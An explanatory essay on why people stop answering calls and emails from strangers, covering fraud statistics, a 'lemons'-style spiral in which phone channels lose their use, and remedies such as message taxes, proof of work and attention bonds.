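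The loss figures are also inconclusive. Americans reported losing $893 million in 2025 to scams linked to AI, including cloned voices and fake videos promoting investments, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion the FBI counted for all internet crime, although many victims wouldn't know that AI was involved. Older people bore 39% of the AI-linked losses and 37% of all internet crime losses, so there is no sign yet that AI scams hit them unusually hard.

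The evidence therefore supports premise 5 better as a prediction than as a description of what has happened to American phones. The columnist's case in China may be different, because AI sales calls there are already very cheap.

### Rare calls that matter

Another objection is that averages mislead when a few calls matter enormously. The Huxiu columnist has kept the same number since primary school, partly hoping an old friend might call, and now puts the chance of that at perhaps one in ten thousand.

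The rule can account for this if *V* is large enough. If one call in 10,000 were from the friend and the rest were unwanted, answering them all would cost about $5,500 at the lower level of risk. At 76 calls a month, it would also take 11 years. Some people would pay that to find a lost friend, but they probably don't need to, because a friend who bothered to call is likely to leave a message. The objection is much stronger for calls that are both important and urgent, such as one from a hospital trying to reach a relative.

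A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100,000 has the same average loss as a certain loss of $100, but most people would much rather lose the $100. Someone who could lose their life savings should therefore set *L* higher than the average loss.

### Older people, small firms and people waiting for news

Older people seem better than younger ones at avoiding fraud, but they lose more when it succeeds. In the FTC data for 2024, 24% of fraud reports from people in their seventies involved a loss, compared with 44% from people in their twenties. The difference may partly be because older people are more willing to report a scam that failed. The median loss was $417 for people in their twenties, $1,000 for those in their seventies, and $1,650 for those aged 80 and over.

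Phone scams are a particular danger for older people. The FTC reports that people aged 60 and over lost a median of $2,210 to phone scams, compared with $650 to scams that began on social media. In 2025, people aged 80 and over were the only age group for whom phone calls were the costliest form of contact by scammers.

The average loss is far above these medians. People aged 60 and over filed about 123,000 reports with a loss, according to Rijo's *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (2026), which works out at roughly $24,000 per report. The 6% of these victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

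If a retired person stands to lose $15,000 and one unwanted call in 5,000 succeeds, the threshold for a *V* of $5 is 41%, which seems to justify ignoring strangers. But older people also get more calls from clinics, and if those raise *V* to $50, the threshold falls to 6%. Saving the clinics' numbers solves this problem, because the remaining calls from strangers are then mostly ones the person can miss without losing much.

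A small firm can rarely ignore strangers, because every new customer is a stranger at first. If a job brings a roofer $300 in profit, and half the people who get no answer call another roofer, *V* is $150. The roofer should answer even if only about one call in 80 is from a customer and one in 1,000 unwanted calls succeeds.

Fraudsters can take advantage of businesses that answer calls from strangers. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* describes a woman who took a call at her business from a man posing as a sheriff's sergeant. He told her that she had missed a jury trial and that there were two warrants for her arrest. She withdrew money and put it into a bitcoin machine before she realised it was a scam. For a business like hers, a rule about payments, such as not giving any caller money on the day of the call, makes more sense than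 a rule about which calls to answer.

People waiting for news need to answer strangers only until it comes. A patient expecting test results this week has a high *p* and a high *V*, and both will fall once the results arrive.

### Email can wait

An email doesn't interrupt anyone who has turned notifications off. People can read it when they have time, look up the sender, and ask somebody else before they reply. If reading an email takes five seconds, it costs about 3.5 cents of the reader's time, a seventh of the cost assumed for a call.

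Ignoring an email also does more harm to a wanted sender than ignoring a call. A missed caller may still leave a voicemail, but deleting an email unread usually loses the whole message. A contact worth $50, which had a *V* of $5 by phone, might have one of nearly $50 by email. With the median email loss of $600 and one unwanted email in 5,000 succeeding, the threshold is 0.3%, so it is worth reading 320 emails from strangers to find one that is wanted.

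At that point, the risk of fraud is a bigger drawback than the time spent reading, since the 320 emails take only about 27 minutes. If the reader checks every request before acting on it, reading is worthwhile even when only one email in about 1,400 is wanted. The reader can also rule out many emails in a second each by glancing at the subject line.

The argument for ignoring strangers is therefore much weaker for email than for calls. It can still hold for someone who gets hundreds of pitches a day, since attention runs out and the last half hour of reading is more tiring than the first. It also holds for people who know they act on emails hastily. But for most people, setting strangers' emails aside to read once a day is better than refusing them.

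### Screening instead of ignoring

The rule compares answering with ignoring, but screening may be better than either. Suppose the columnist's phone asks unknown callers for a name and a reason, and ten of the 13 couriers respond but only six of the 63 unwanted callers do. The columnist then picks up 16 calls instead of 76. At the higher level of risk, the ten couriers bring $50, the attention costs $4 and the expected fraud loss is $9. Screening gains $37 for the month, while answering every call loses $48 and ignoring every call gains nothing.

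This assumes that fraudsters are no better than sellers at getting through. If the six who answer include every fraudster, the expected loss is still about $95 and screening is no better than answering everything. Screening is better than ignoring strangers only if it removes at least half of the fraud risk, and voice agents will make that harder.

### What one person's choice costs others

The rule counts only the recipient's gains and losses, so following it can mean ignoring a call that would be worth answering if the caller's interests counted too. Suppose each missed call costs a courier $5 for a second trip. With the columnist's own $5, the total gain from answering is $10, and at the higher level of risk the threshold falls from 27% to 15%. The columnist's base rate of 17% is between the two thresholds, so it makes sense for the columnist to ignore the calls, even though answering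 them would leave the columnist and the couriers together about $16 a month better off.

But answering can also harm other people, because a successful fraud pays for more calls. At four cents for a two-minute conversation with a voice agent, $1,500 of stolen money buys 37,500 more calls. Someone who ignores strangers helps make fraud less profitable, which slightly benefits everyone else with a phone.

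## How a channel comes to be abandoned, and who loses

When many people ignore calls from strangers, some strangers with good reasons to call stop trying. Spam then makes up a larger share of the remaining calls, and everyone has even less reason to answer.

### What counts as abandonment

People can abandon a channel for some purposes and keep it for others. Many still use their phones to talk to friends but don't answer numbers they don't recognise, so the phone no longer works for first contact. Others keep a number mainly for deliveries and login codes. The Huxiu columnist, for example, now uses a phone number mostly to receive login codes. The phone still rings when a stranger calls, so the caller can't tell that its owner has lost interest in calls.

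Some people consider giving up their number. Alma Oliphant and her husband liked having a landline until the unwanted calls started, according to WSOC TV's *Unwanted calls* (2026). She counted 250 rings in six days, or about one every 23 minutes over a 16-hour day. If they get rid of the line, they will lose calls from any friends who have no other number for them.

Email is more likely to end up being used only for codes and receipts. Most websites identify customers by their email address and send password resets to it, so someone who closes an email account may lose access to many others. Keeping the account is little trouble, because email can arrive silently. Strangers' messages still arrive, and the senders get no failure notice, even if the owner opens the account only to look for a code. The number of email accounts in use is therefore a poor guide to how many people a stranger can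 reach.

### The spiral

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how bad used cars, or lemons, can drive good ones off the market. Buyers can't tell which cars are good, so they offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and don't sell. The average car on the market is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners of better cars decide not to sell.

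The same thing can happen to phone calls, except that callers want an answer instead of a price. Suppose strangers make 100 wanted calls and 400 unwanted ones, so the base rate is 20%. Each recipient has a threshold, the lowest base rate at which answering is worthwhile, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 50%. At a base rate of 20%, 40% of people answer, so 40 wanted calls get through and 60 fail. If half of the callers who fail give up, 70 wanted calls remain alongside the same 400 unwanted ones. The base rate is then about 15%, and only 30% of people answer.

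| Round | Wanted calls | Unwanted calls | Base rate | Share who answer | Wanted calls answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 20% | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 400 | 15% | 30% | 21 |
| 3 | 45 | 400 | 10% | 20% | 9 |
| 4 | 27 | 400 | 6% | 13% | 3 |

By the fourth round, only three wanted callers get through, although spammers have made no extra calls. Each recipient has made a sensible choice given the calls coming in.

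The decline can also start slowly. With 400 wanted and 400 unwanted calls, the base rate is 50% and everybody answers, so no wanted caller has a reason to leave. If spammers add 100 calls, the base rate falls to 44% and 11% of people stop answering. In the first round, 22 of the 400 wanted callers give up, which hardly anyone would notice. But the losses grow, and after eight rounds the base rate is below 20%.

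A base rate of 20% is realistic in some countries. Truecaller's *The machine era of spam calls* (2026) reports that the company identified 79% of unknown calls in Indonesia as spam or fraud in 2025. In Chile the share was 70%, up from 51% six months earlier. Hiya's *State of the Call 2024* (2024) gives a much lower figure, 28% of the 46.75 billion unknown calls the company processed in 2023. Both companies count only the calls their software flags, so the true share of unwanted calls is probably higher.

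### When spammers leave too

Spammers also earn less when fewer people answer, so some may stop calling, though the example has so far assumed that they all continue. The base rate falls only if wanted callers leave faster than unwanted ones. If 120 of the 400 unwanted calls had stopped after the first round, 70 of the remaining 350 calls would be wanted. The base rate would still be 20% and 40% of people would still answer, so a wanted caller would be as likely to get through as before.

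Whether spammers leave depends partly on how much they pay for unanswered calls. If a seller pays callers $20 an hour, letting a phone ring for 30 seconds costs about 17 cents, and a two-minute conversation costs about 70 cents more. When 40% of people answer, each conversation takes two and a half calls and costs $1.12 in total. When only 10% answer, it takes ten calls and costs $2.37. A seller who makes $50 on a sale then needs one sale in every 21 conversations to break even, instead of one in 45, and many would give up.

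A voice agent costs almost nothing while a phone rings, if the seller pays only for minutes of conversation. At the low Chinese price, a two-minute conversation costs about four cents whether 40% or 10% of people answer. The seller makes fewer sales as answer rates fall, but still needs only one sale in 1,250 conversations. So cheap AI calls remove much of the pressure on spammers to leave. (This pressure was already weak for call centres whose machines dial many numbers and bring in a person only when someone picks up.)

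Spammers may even call more. If the answer rate falls from 40% to 30%, they have to make a third more calls, 533 instead of 400, to have as many conversations. With 70 wanted calls, that lowers the share of calls that are wanted to 12%, and only 23% of people answer.

Fraudsters are also likely to keep calling longer than honest sellers, because the money from one victim can cover the cost of many failed calls. As sellers drop out, a larger share of unwanted calls is dangerous. People then have reason to become more selective about which calls they answer, which speeds up the channel's decline.

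### How far it has gone

Most Americans were already ignoring calls from unknown numbers before voice agents became cheap. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020) reports an independent survey of people recruited through randomly chosen home addresses. The newer surveys come from companies that sell protection from unwanted calls. Hiya's *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel* covers six countries. Truecaller's *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* and a survey by the privacy company Cloaked, which Information Security Buzz describes, cover the United States.

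| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, July 2020 | 10,211 US adults | 19% generally answer unknown numbers, 67% don't but check any voicemail, 14% ignore both |
| Hiya, December 2025 to January 2026 | Over 12,000 people in six countries | 14% answer at once, 41% wait to see if the caller leaves a voicemail, 28% reject the call |
| Truecaller, February to March 2026 | 1,614 US consumers | 82% ignored important calls or texts in the past year for fear of a scam |
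| Cloaked, published July 2026 | 1,000 Americans | 66% have missed an important call because they screened unknown numbers |

About eight in ten people in Cloaked's survey said they rarely or never answer calls or texts from unknown numbers. In 2020, Pew found that about eight in ten generally didn't answer calls from unknown numbers. The questions differ, but there is no sign in these figures that answering collapsed between the two surveys. If there was a spiral, most of it seems to have happened before 2020.

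Truecaller's figure rose from 59% in 2024 to 82%, a much bigger change. It covers texts as well as calls, so it can rise while the answer rate for calls stays steady. Fear may also have grown among people who were already ignoring strangers. But the result suits Truecaller's business, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Neither the 82% nor the 66% measures the share of wanted calls people miss. Someone who missed one important call years ago counts towards Cloaked's 66% as much as someone who misses one every week. People can also report only the missed calls they later learned were important, and they can't learn that if the caller never tries again.

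In China, people missed an average of 68% of calls from unknown numbers each day in 2025, and those aged 25 to 40 missed 76%, according to a survey cited by Shanghai's consumer council and reported by Huxiu. These are percentages of calls rather than people, and someone could have missed a call because they were asleep or in a meeting. YouGov found that 31% of people in China and 32% in India often answer unknown numbers, compared with 13% of Americans.

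Pew found that Americans aged 18 to 29 were more likely than older people to answer unknown numbers, despite young people's reputation for hating phone calls. In YouGov's results, 34% of people aged 55 and over never answer unknown numbers, compared with 19% of those aged 18 to 24. Younger people may be waiting for more calls from employers and landlords whose numbers they haven't saved.

Fear of fraud can't be the whole explanation either. In Pew's survey, Black and Hispanic adults were more likely to answer than white adults, as were people with low incomes compared with those with higher incomes. These groups were also more likely to think that impostors often try to steal personal information. Perhaps they answer anyway because they could lose a shift or a benefit payment if they missed a call.

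### What stops the spiral

In the worked example, answering eventually falls almost to zero. Real channels seem to stop well before that, for several reasons.

In the example, half of the wanted callers who fail to get through give up in every round. In practice the rate should slow down, because the first to leave are probably those who can easily send a message instead or who didn't need much. Those who remain include callers with no good alternative, such as a courier outside a locked building, who will keep ringing.

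Callers also don't choose numbers at random. People with leaking roofs call roofers, who nearly always answer, so they have no reason to give up on the phone. The same applies to a clinic calling patients who are waiting for test results. The phone can keep working well for these calls even if people answer hardly any other calls from strangers.

Voicemail also helps, because a caller who gets no answer can still reach the person by leaving a message. If callers in the example could leave a message for the 67% of people in Pew's survey who check voicemail, far fewer than 60 of the first 100 would fail.

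Finally, phone companies can block spam before the phone rings. If they had blocked 300 of the original 400 unwanted calls and no wanted ones, the share of wanted calls would have risen from 20% to 50%, and everybody would have answered. A fairly good filter can therefore reverse the spiral. But people would have to trust the filter first, because those who have stopped answering won't notice that the calls have improved.

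### Where people go, and how spam follows

People who stop taking calls often move to messaging apps. Huxiu describes a new etiquette among young Chinese people, who text by default and ask by message whether it's a good time to call. This lets both sides reply when they like, but it only works if they can already message each other. WeChat, China's main messaging app, generally requires a person to accept someone as a contact before the two can chat.

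WhatsApp is less closed, since anyone with a person's number can usually message them there. *Clamping down on scam calls from abroad*, from the UK telecoms regulator Ofcom, notes that consumers increasingly use services like WhatsApp and that scammers have followed them.

Some scammers use phone calls to get people onto WhatsApp. In September 2026, many people in Britain reported calls about jobs or calls that just asked them to add the caller on WhatsApp, according to *Why everyone is suddenly getting more scam calls* (LADbible, 2026). Ofcom warned about automated "job offer" calls on 2 October. A week later, *Complaints about ‘robo calls’ using automated voice triple in three months* (Wise, 2026) reported that the UK's data regulator was investigating. Virgin Media O2 had seen only a "slight uptick" over several months in the calls it flagged as suspicious, so calls may have increased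 less than complaints.

Moving the conversation to WhatsApp helps a scammer in several ways. WhatsApp encrypts its messages and calls, so a phone company can't screen them. Anyone who responds has shown some interest in the offer, so the scammer can ignore everybody else. And once the victim saves the scammer's number as a contact, most call screening no longer applies to it.

Virgin Media O2 suggested that AI might be a factor, but these calls don't need it. According to heise online's *LKA warns against automated calls, for example to make WhatsApp contact*, police in Lower Saxony, Germany, warned of a nearly identical message. It was two sentences long, so a recording would be enough. The method also predates 2026. Hiya's *Top 10 phone scams in the UK in 2025* reports that job scams of this kind appeared in Spain in late 2024 and were the most common phone scam in the UK by mid-2025. AI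 could be more useful in the WhatsApp conversation after the call.

Even if everyone moved to a fully closed app, fraudsters could still get in by taking over accounts. One woman told the polling company Gallup that a scammer using her friend's social media account had asked her for a $60 loan. The request didn't seem strange because her friend sometimes needed money.

### What pollsters have lost

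Pollsters have kept some of the best records of how hard it is to reach strangers. *Telephone Polling On The Decline* (2019) reports that the response rate for Pew's phone polls, meaning the share of sampled households that complete an interview, fell from 36% in 1997 to 28% in 2001, 21% in 2006 and 9% in 2012. It stayed at about 9% until 2016, then fell to 7% in 2017 and 6% in 2018.

Refusals contributed more to the early decline in response rates than unanswered calls did. MarketingCharts (2012) reports that Pew reached an adult in 90% of households in 1997 and 62% in 2012. Dividing the response rates by these figures shows that about 40% of the households it reached gave an interview in 1997, compared with about 15% in 2012. If people had remained as willing to take part, the response rate in 2012 would have been about 25%, even with fewer people answering.

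More recently, unanswered calls seem to have become the main problem for some pollsters. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School Poll in Wisconsin, told NOTUS that about 99% of the poll's cold calls went unanswered, and that 35% to 45% of those who picked up agreed to an interview (*Apple's New iOS Update Could Further Damage an Already Struggling Polling Industry*). That works out to roughly 250 calls per interview, or 200,000 calls for a poll of 800 people.

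Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) names the rise in robocalls as a possible cause of the drop after 2016. People easily mistake a pollster's unfamiliar number for a sales call. Phones and apps also mislabelled some survey calls as spam, including calls made for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Low response rates don't necessarily make polls wrong. Pew found little relationship between response rates and accuracy in studies from 1997 to 2016, and nonpartisan polls in 2018 were more accurate on average than those for earlier midterms since 1998. Pollsters can correct for some gaps by giving more weight to groups that responded less. Weighting fails when the people who respond differ from the rest of their group in what the poll measures. Pew gives volunteering as an example, presumably because people who volunteer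 are also more willing to answer surveys. A phone poll about whether people answer strangers would have the same problem, but Pew ran its 2020 survey online.

The clearer loss is money, and higher costs push pollsters towards smaller samples or longer surveys. Pew now does most of its US polling with an online panel. It recruits the panel by randomly selecting home addresses instead of relying on volunteers, so nearly every adult still has a chance of being included. A small local pollster may not be able to afford a panel like this.

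This is why Apple's screening features worried pollsters before they came out. The pollster Ruffini, in *How Apple Could Send Democracy to the Spam Folder*, predicted that local polling "could all but disappear", because few people would check a separate folder for texts from unknown senders. Public health surveys would suffer too. Ruffini pointed out that Congress had exempted survey research from many limits on telemarketing because the research served the public. Online polls that anyone can join are cheaper but often have too few participants in any one state or town.

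Others expected a smaller effect. The Democratic pollster Adam Carlson told NOTUS that the change was "not quite as devastating as it seems", since users have to turn the filter on. The Republican pollster Conor Maguire agreed that it wouldn't transform the business but thought it would raise costs for everyone. The increase would hurt smaller campaigns most, because they rely on cheap text polls, while incumbents can usually afford live interviews. Franklin thought state polls were more exposed than national ones. National pollsters often question the same people again and can ask them to save the number, but the Marquette poll picks new people from Wisconsin's voter list.

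Ruffini's strongest claims assumed that most iPhones would start screening strangers, but screening is off by default. Ruffini also wrote that phone users should decide whether pollsters can reach them, and an optional setting lets them do that. Ruffini's objection would be much stronger if Apple turned screening on for everyone.

### Health, work and newcomers

Among ordinary callers, clinics may lose the most. One in three people in Cloaked's survey had missed a call from a doctor, hospital or other healthcare provider. EMARKETER's *Spam concerns are making it harder for providers to reach patients* cites a Cloaked survey in which medical calls made up 45% of the legitimate calls people missed. The two figures may be the same result. If 45% of the 66% who had missed an important call named a medical one, that is 30% of everyone surveyed, or nearly one in three.

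*When Consumers Stop Answering, Everyone Loses*, from the mobile network trade body GSMA, says that hospitals struggle to confirm surgeries and arrange urgent follow-up care when patients don't answer. A missed confirmation could waste a slot that another patient would have taken. Consumer Reports' *Why robocalls are even worse than you thought* passes on advice to use the websites where many clinics post messages and results for their patients. This works well for existing patients who check the site, but not for someone whose first contact with a hospital is a call about an injured relative.

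Contact tracing is harder still. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health officials called people who had been near an infected person and asked them to stay at home. Hardly anyone would have saved the caller's number, and each day's delay gave the virus more time to spread. Pew reported in 2020 that some health authorities were struggling to reach people.

Most people in Pew's survey would have heard a tracer's voicemail, but 14% said they generally ignored both calls and voicemails. These people were also less likely to say they would speak to an official, share information or quarantine, so getting them to answer would have prevented fewer infections than getting the same number of other people to answer. Still, the people they infected had no say in whether the tracer's call was answered.

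When calls go unanswered, employers lose candidates and people miss out on jobs. In Cloaked's survey, 18% of people had missed a call from an employer or recruiter, 16% from a pharmacy or insurer and 15% from a financial institution, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Spam scams are making Americans ignore calls*. Job scams make this worse. *Be scam aware*, a notice from the recruitment site jobs.ac.uk, warns that a call or text about a job someone hasn't applied for is "highly likely to be a scam". The advice is sound, but that description also fits a real recruiter with an unexpected offer.

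Newcomers have the most to lose because they start out in nobody's contacts. Suppose a graduate moves to a new city and calls 20 people in the same field for advice. If four in five ignore unknown numbers, only four answer. Someone who grew up there might already be in several of those people's contacts. Newcomers also need to answer more strangers, since every landlord, employer and clinic is a stranger at first.

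### Do closed channels protect people?

Ignoring strangers does prevent some fraud, and fraud is common. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) describes a representative survey of 5,173 American adults, funded by banks, phone companies and technology companies. Six percent said they had lost money to a scam in 2025, with a median loss of $500 and an average of $5,578. Gallup estimates total losses at $68 billion, more than four times what people reported to the FTC.

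About 15% of the scams began with a phone call and 10% with a text. If scams that began by phone cost as much on average as the rest, they took about $10 billion, or $40 for every American adult. But most people were ignoring unknown numbers. If the fifth who generally answer suffered nearly all these losses, they lost closer to $200 each on average. The people who ignored unknown numbers may have avoided similar losses, if they would have been just as easy to deceive.

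That is a substantial benefit, but most fraud starts elsewhere, as the FTC's figures also showed. In Gallup's survey, 17% of scams began with a purchase on a website and 12% with a post on social media. One woman who had been searching for airline tickets said, "I went looking for the scam." About 45% of the scams involved a phone call at some point, three times the share that began with one. In most of those cases the victim was already dealing with the scammer when the call came, so a rule against answering strangers might not have helped.

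The benefit of ignoring strangers also depends on how much a person would lose by missing a genuine call. Gallup found higher rates of fraud among people with lower incomes and people of colour, and Pew found that people with low incomes and Black and Hispanic adults are more likely to answer strangers, which may explain part of the difference in fraud. Of the lower-income households hit by a scam, 58% suffered at least moderate financial hardship, so they would gain a lot from avoiding scams. But if they answer because a missed call can mean a lost job, following advice to ignore strangers could also cause them hardship.

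## Making strangers pay or be vouched for

Recipients could keep accepting messages from strangers by asking each sender to pay for each message, use computer time to send it, leave a deposit, or provide a guarantee from someone the recipient trusts.

### A tax on every message

The simplest charge is a tax, or postage, that the sender pays to a government or mail provider for each message. People then write only if the message is worth more to them than the sending cost plus the tax. A one-cent tax would have stopped the Storm pharmacy's emails, because the pharmacy sent about 12 million of them for every $50 of profit and would have owed $120,000 in tax.

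Legitimate senders would pay the tax too. At one cent per email, it would have cost them $91 billion a year in 2004, according to the slides for Laurie and Clayton's *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, or about $157 for each person then using email. A charity would pay $1,000 to send a newsletter to 100,000 people who had asked for it. *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004) points out that a tax also has no effect on messages that are worth a lot to the sender and nothing to the recipient.

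Kraut and colleagues tested email postage in an experiment. Senders who had to pay chose their recipients more carefully and sent fewer messages, especially when they paid per message instead of a flat fee. But recipients did not take postage as a sign that a message was worth reading.

In 2006, AOL and Yahoo announced a scheme that would let bulk senders pay between a quarter of a cent and one cent per email to skip the spam filter. Charities and campaign groups objected. Marshall Van Alstyne, one of the economists behind the attention bond, told BU Today that the scheme would probably reduce deceptive email but increase advertising, because honest advertisers could afford a penny (*How to kill spam dead in its tracks*).

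### Paying with computer time

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that each message should require computation to send. The sender's computer has to solve a moderately hard puzzle, and the recipient's computer checks the answer. This method is called proof of work.

In Hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and runs them through a function that returns an unpredictable string of ones and zeros. It keeps changing the number until the string starts with enough zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work, so 20 zeros take about a million tries, while checking the answer takes one. A spammer can't reuse the answer to email someone else because it contains the recipient's address.

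The puzzle has to be hard enough to stop spammers without stopping everyone else. Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard in two ways. If spammers buy their own machines, each machine has to earn about $2 a day, $1 for running costs and $1 for its owner's labour. Advertisers had once paid spammers 0.1 cents per email, so a machine breaks even at 2,000 emails a day. If spammers instead hijack a million machines, the puzzle has to limit each one to 250 emails a day to hold spam to 1% of legitimate email.

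| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a day per spamming machine | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Emails a day from an honest sender's machine | 500, if it is four times slower | 250 |
| Honest customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The last two rows come from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The average computer sent about 60 emails a day that would have needed a puzzle, but some sent many more. The hourly limit affects more people because spammers' machines run all day, while many people turn on a computer shortly before writing email.

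Liu replied in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007) that senders with a good record could get an easy puzzle, and new senders and known spammers a hard one. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, similarly proposed requiring puzzles only for suspected spam. Adam Back, who invented Hashcash, was using it in 2004 to reduce false positives, without requiring it from everyone.

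These amended versions would spare most regular senders the hard puzzle. But in the blog post *Another try at proof-of-work e-postage*, John Levine (2006) objected that spammers would look up which hijacked machines had good records and send from those. He added that Dwork agreed hijacked machines had made proof of work unusable. The amended versions also depend on a filter or reputation system to decide who gets the hard puzzle, and an honest stranger with a new domain would often get it.

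Proof of work is even weaker against targeted fraud. At $1 a day per machine, 346 seconds of computing costs 0.4 cents. Adding that would have multiplied the Storm botnet's price of 0.008 cents per email by about 50, but it raises the three-cent cost of an AI-written spear-phishing email by only an eighth.

### How an attention bond works

An attention bond is a sum that a stranger puts at risk to reach a recipient, who may keep it if the message was unwanted. Loder and colleagues describe the steps:

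1. The recipient chooses the size of the bond and exempts everyone on their allowlist.
2. A stranger who wants to write pays the bond to a third party, which holds it.
3. The recipient's mail system confirms the payment and delivers the message.
4. The recipient reads the message and may keep the bond, for any reason.
5. If the recipient does nothing, the stranger gets the money back after a set time. The recipient can also add the stranger to the allowlist, so that later messages need no bond.

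A filter estimates a message's value from its text and sender, but the sender already knows what it says and why they are sending it. The bond gives them a reason to use that knowledge. If the bond is *φ* and the recipient keeps it with probability *p*, the sender expects to lose *pφ*, so they send the message only if it is worth more to them than *pφ* plus the cost of sending it.

Suppose the bond is $1. A roofer who has seen a hole in someone's roof might think there is a 5% chance of losing the bond, an expected cost of five cents. If the roofer writes to every house on the street and nine in ten owners keep the bond, each message costs 90 cents on average, so the roofer will probably check which roofs need work before writing. A misleading subject line doesn't help, because recipients read the message before deciding whether to keep the bond.

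Loder and colleagues suggest that a recipient might return a bond to show a real interest in hearing more. A recipient known for returning bonds will also attract senders who couldn't otherwise afford to risk the money, and an employer competing for good applicants needs to avoid annoying them. These reasons are weakest for someone who gets many messages and needs none of them.

### How a bond can beat a perfect filter

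Even a perfect filter, which blocks exactly the messages the recipient doesn't want, would block messages like the research firm's survey, which benefit the sender more than they inconvenience the recipient. A bond lets the sender pay the recipient for that inconvenience.

This example follows the assumptions of Loder and colleagues. There are 100 possible messages, each worth between 0 and 10 cents to its sender. After the cost of reading, each is worth between −9 and 1 cent to its recipient, an average loss of 4 cents per message. All values in these ranges are equally likely, and a message's value to its sender is unrelated to its value to its recipient. Sending is free, and recipients keep every bond.

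| Rule | Messages delivered | Senders gain | Recipients gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open channel | 100 | $5.00 | −$4.00 | $1.00 |
| Perfect filter | 10 | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.55 |
| Bond of 7 cents | 30 | $0.45 | $0.90 | $1.35 |
| Bond of 4 cents | 60 | $1.80 | $0 | $1.80 |

In the model, the best bond for recipients is seven cents, which is half the difference between the most a message can be worth to a sender (10 cents) and its average value to a recipient (−4 cents). The best bond for everyone together is four cents, because that equals the average harm to a recipient. Recipients who set their own price therefore charge more than is best for society, as a monopolist does.

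The perfect filter does better when the recipient's gains and losses from messages are large compared with what senders can pay, because a bond then does little to make up for the bad messages. The filter also delivers more of the wanted messages. In the example it passes all ten, while a bond of 7 cents lets through only three on average, because senders don't know which messages are wanted and won't risk 7 cents on one that is worth less than that to them. If they did know, and recipients returned the bond for wanted messages, all ten would arrive.

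The totals would be misleading for fraud, because the model counts every sender's gain as a benefit.

### Who would pay a one-dollar bond

The next table assumes that recipients keep every bond from a spammer or fraudster, but only one in 20 from an honest stranger. The honest stranger's message is worth $2 to them.

| Sender | Expected gain before the bond | Expected cost of the bond | Writes? |
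|---|---|---|---|
| Storm pharmacy, $50 for every 12 million emails | 0.0004 cents | $1 | No |
| Fraudster who takes $1,500 from one person in 5,000 | 30 cents | $1 | No |
| Honest stranger | $2 | 5 cents | Yes |
| Fraudster who takes $1,500 from one person in 100 | $15 | $1 | Yes |

A one-cent bond would be enough to stop the pharmacy. If recipients kept just one bond in 2,000, the pharmacy would lose $60 in bonds for every $50 it made.

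Targeted fraud is much harder to price out. A bond would have to be above $15 to stop every fraudster, and an honest stranger would then lose 75 cents of it on average. The stranger would also need the $15 up front, so a job seeker who wrote to 100 employers would need $1,500.

A $1 bond would still remove much of the advantage AI has given fraudsters. At three cents per personalised email, a fraudster who takes $1,500 from each victim breaks even with one victim per 50,000 emails. With the bond, the fraudster would need one per 1,460 or so. Fraudsters would have to choose their targets well, much as they did when people wrote every email by hand.

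### Fake banks, bond fishing and poor senders

Levine (2008), in *Attention Bonds*, argued that real money in email would attract new kinds of fraud. A fake bank could confirm bonds and never pay them. Criminals could forge mail from a recipient's friends to avoid paying. Mail providers can now check a sender's domain much better than they could in 2008, which helps against forgery but not against a thief who takes over a friend's account. The thief could also spend the account owner's money on bonds. A daily limit of $5 per account would contain this, since the thief could reach only five strangers a day at $1 each.

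Levine's next objection was the cost of the payment system. PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day, and a bond on even one email in a hundred would mean about a thousand times as many. In 2006, Van Alstyne had already suggested to BU Today that internet providers could hold the money and settle accounts much as banks clear cheques. Providers would not need to move money for bonds that recipients return, but they would still have to check every bond, including fake ones, and agree on which other providers to trust.

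Levine also suggested that if we could reliably identify senders, we could judge them by reputation and wouldn't need bonds. That works for people who write often, but not for newcomers, who have no reputation and few ways to show good faith other than posting a bond.

Some recipients would invite messages just to keep the bonds. A fraudster could advertise a job that doesn't exist, ask applicants for a $1 bond, and keep $2,000 from 2,000 applications. AI would make it easy to write the adverts and invent the employers. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that recipients may misrepresent their interests to collect bonds, but expect senders to stop writing to them after losing too much money. However, fraudsters could keep inventing new employers. Giving all the kept bonds to charity would remove the incentive, though recipients would then not be paid for their time. Providers could also show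 senders how often a recipient keeps bonds, as online marketplaces show a seller's ratings.

The hardest objection to answer is that people have very different amounts of money. Levine pointed out that $2 could be a large part of a week's spare money for someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account either. Even a bond that the recipient is almost certain to return is useless to someone who can't post it. A lower bond for poor senders would help, but fraudsters would claim to be poor. Recipients would do better to also accept alternatives to money, such as an introduction.

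### Inboxes that charge

A few people have tried charging strangers. According to Khovanova's *How Much Would You Pay Me to Read Your Email?*, Jim Sanborn, who made the encrypted sculpture Kryptos at the CIA's headquarters, got so many wrong solutions that he began charging $50 to check each one. A fee suits cases like this, where nearly every message is wrong and a correct solver would gladly pay.

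MyJoyOnline's *would you charge people to send you emails* is the best account of a longer trial. Its author, who studies how people make decisions about money and happiness, used a service called Earn to ask strangers to promise a $20 donation to charity, which went through only if the author replied. Over two years, the author made five excellent contacts and received far fewer vague requests, but worried about having missed young people who couldn't afford $20 and had no way of counting them.

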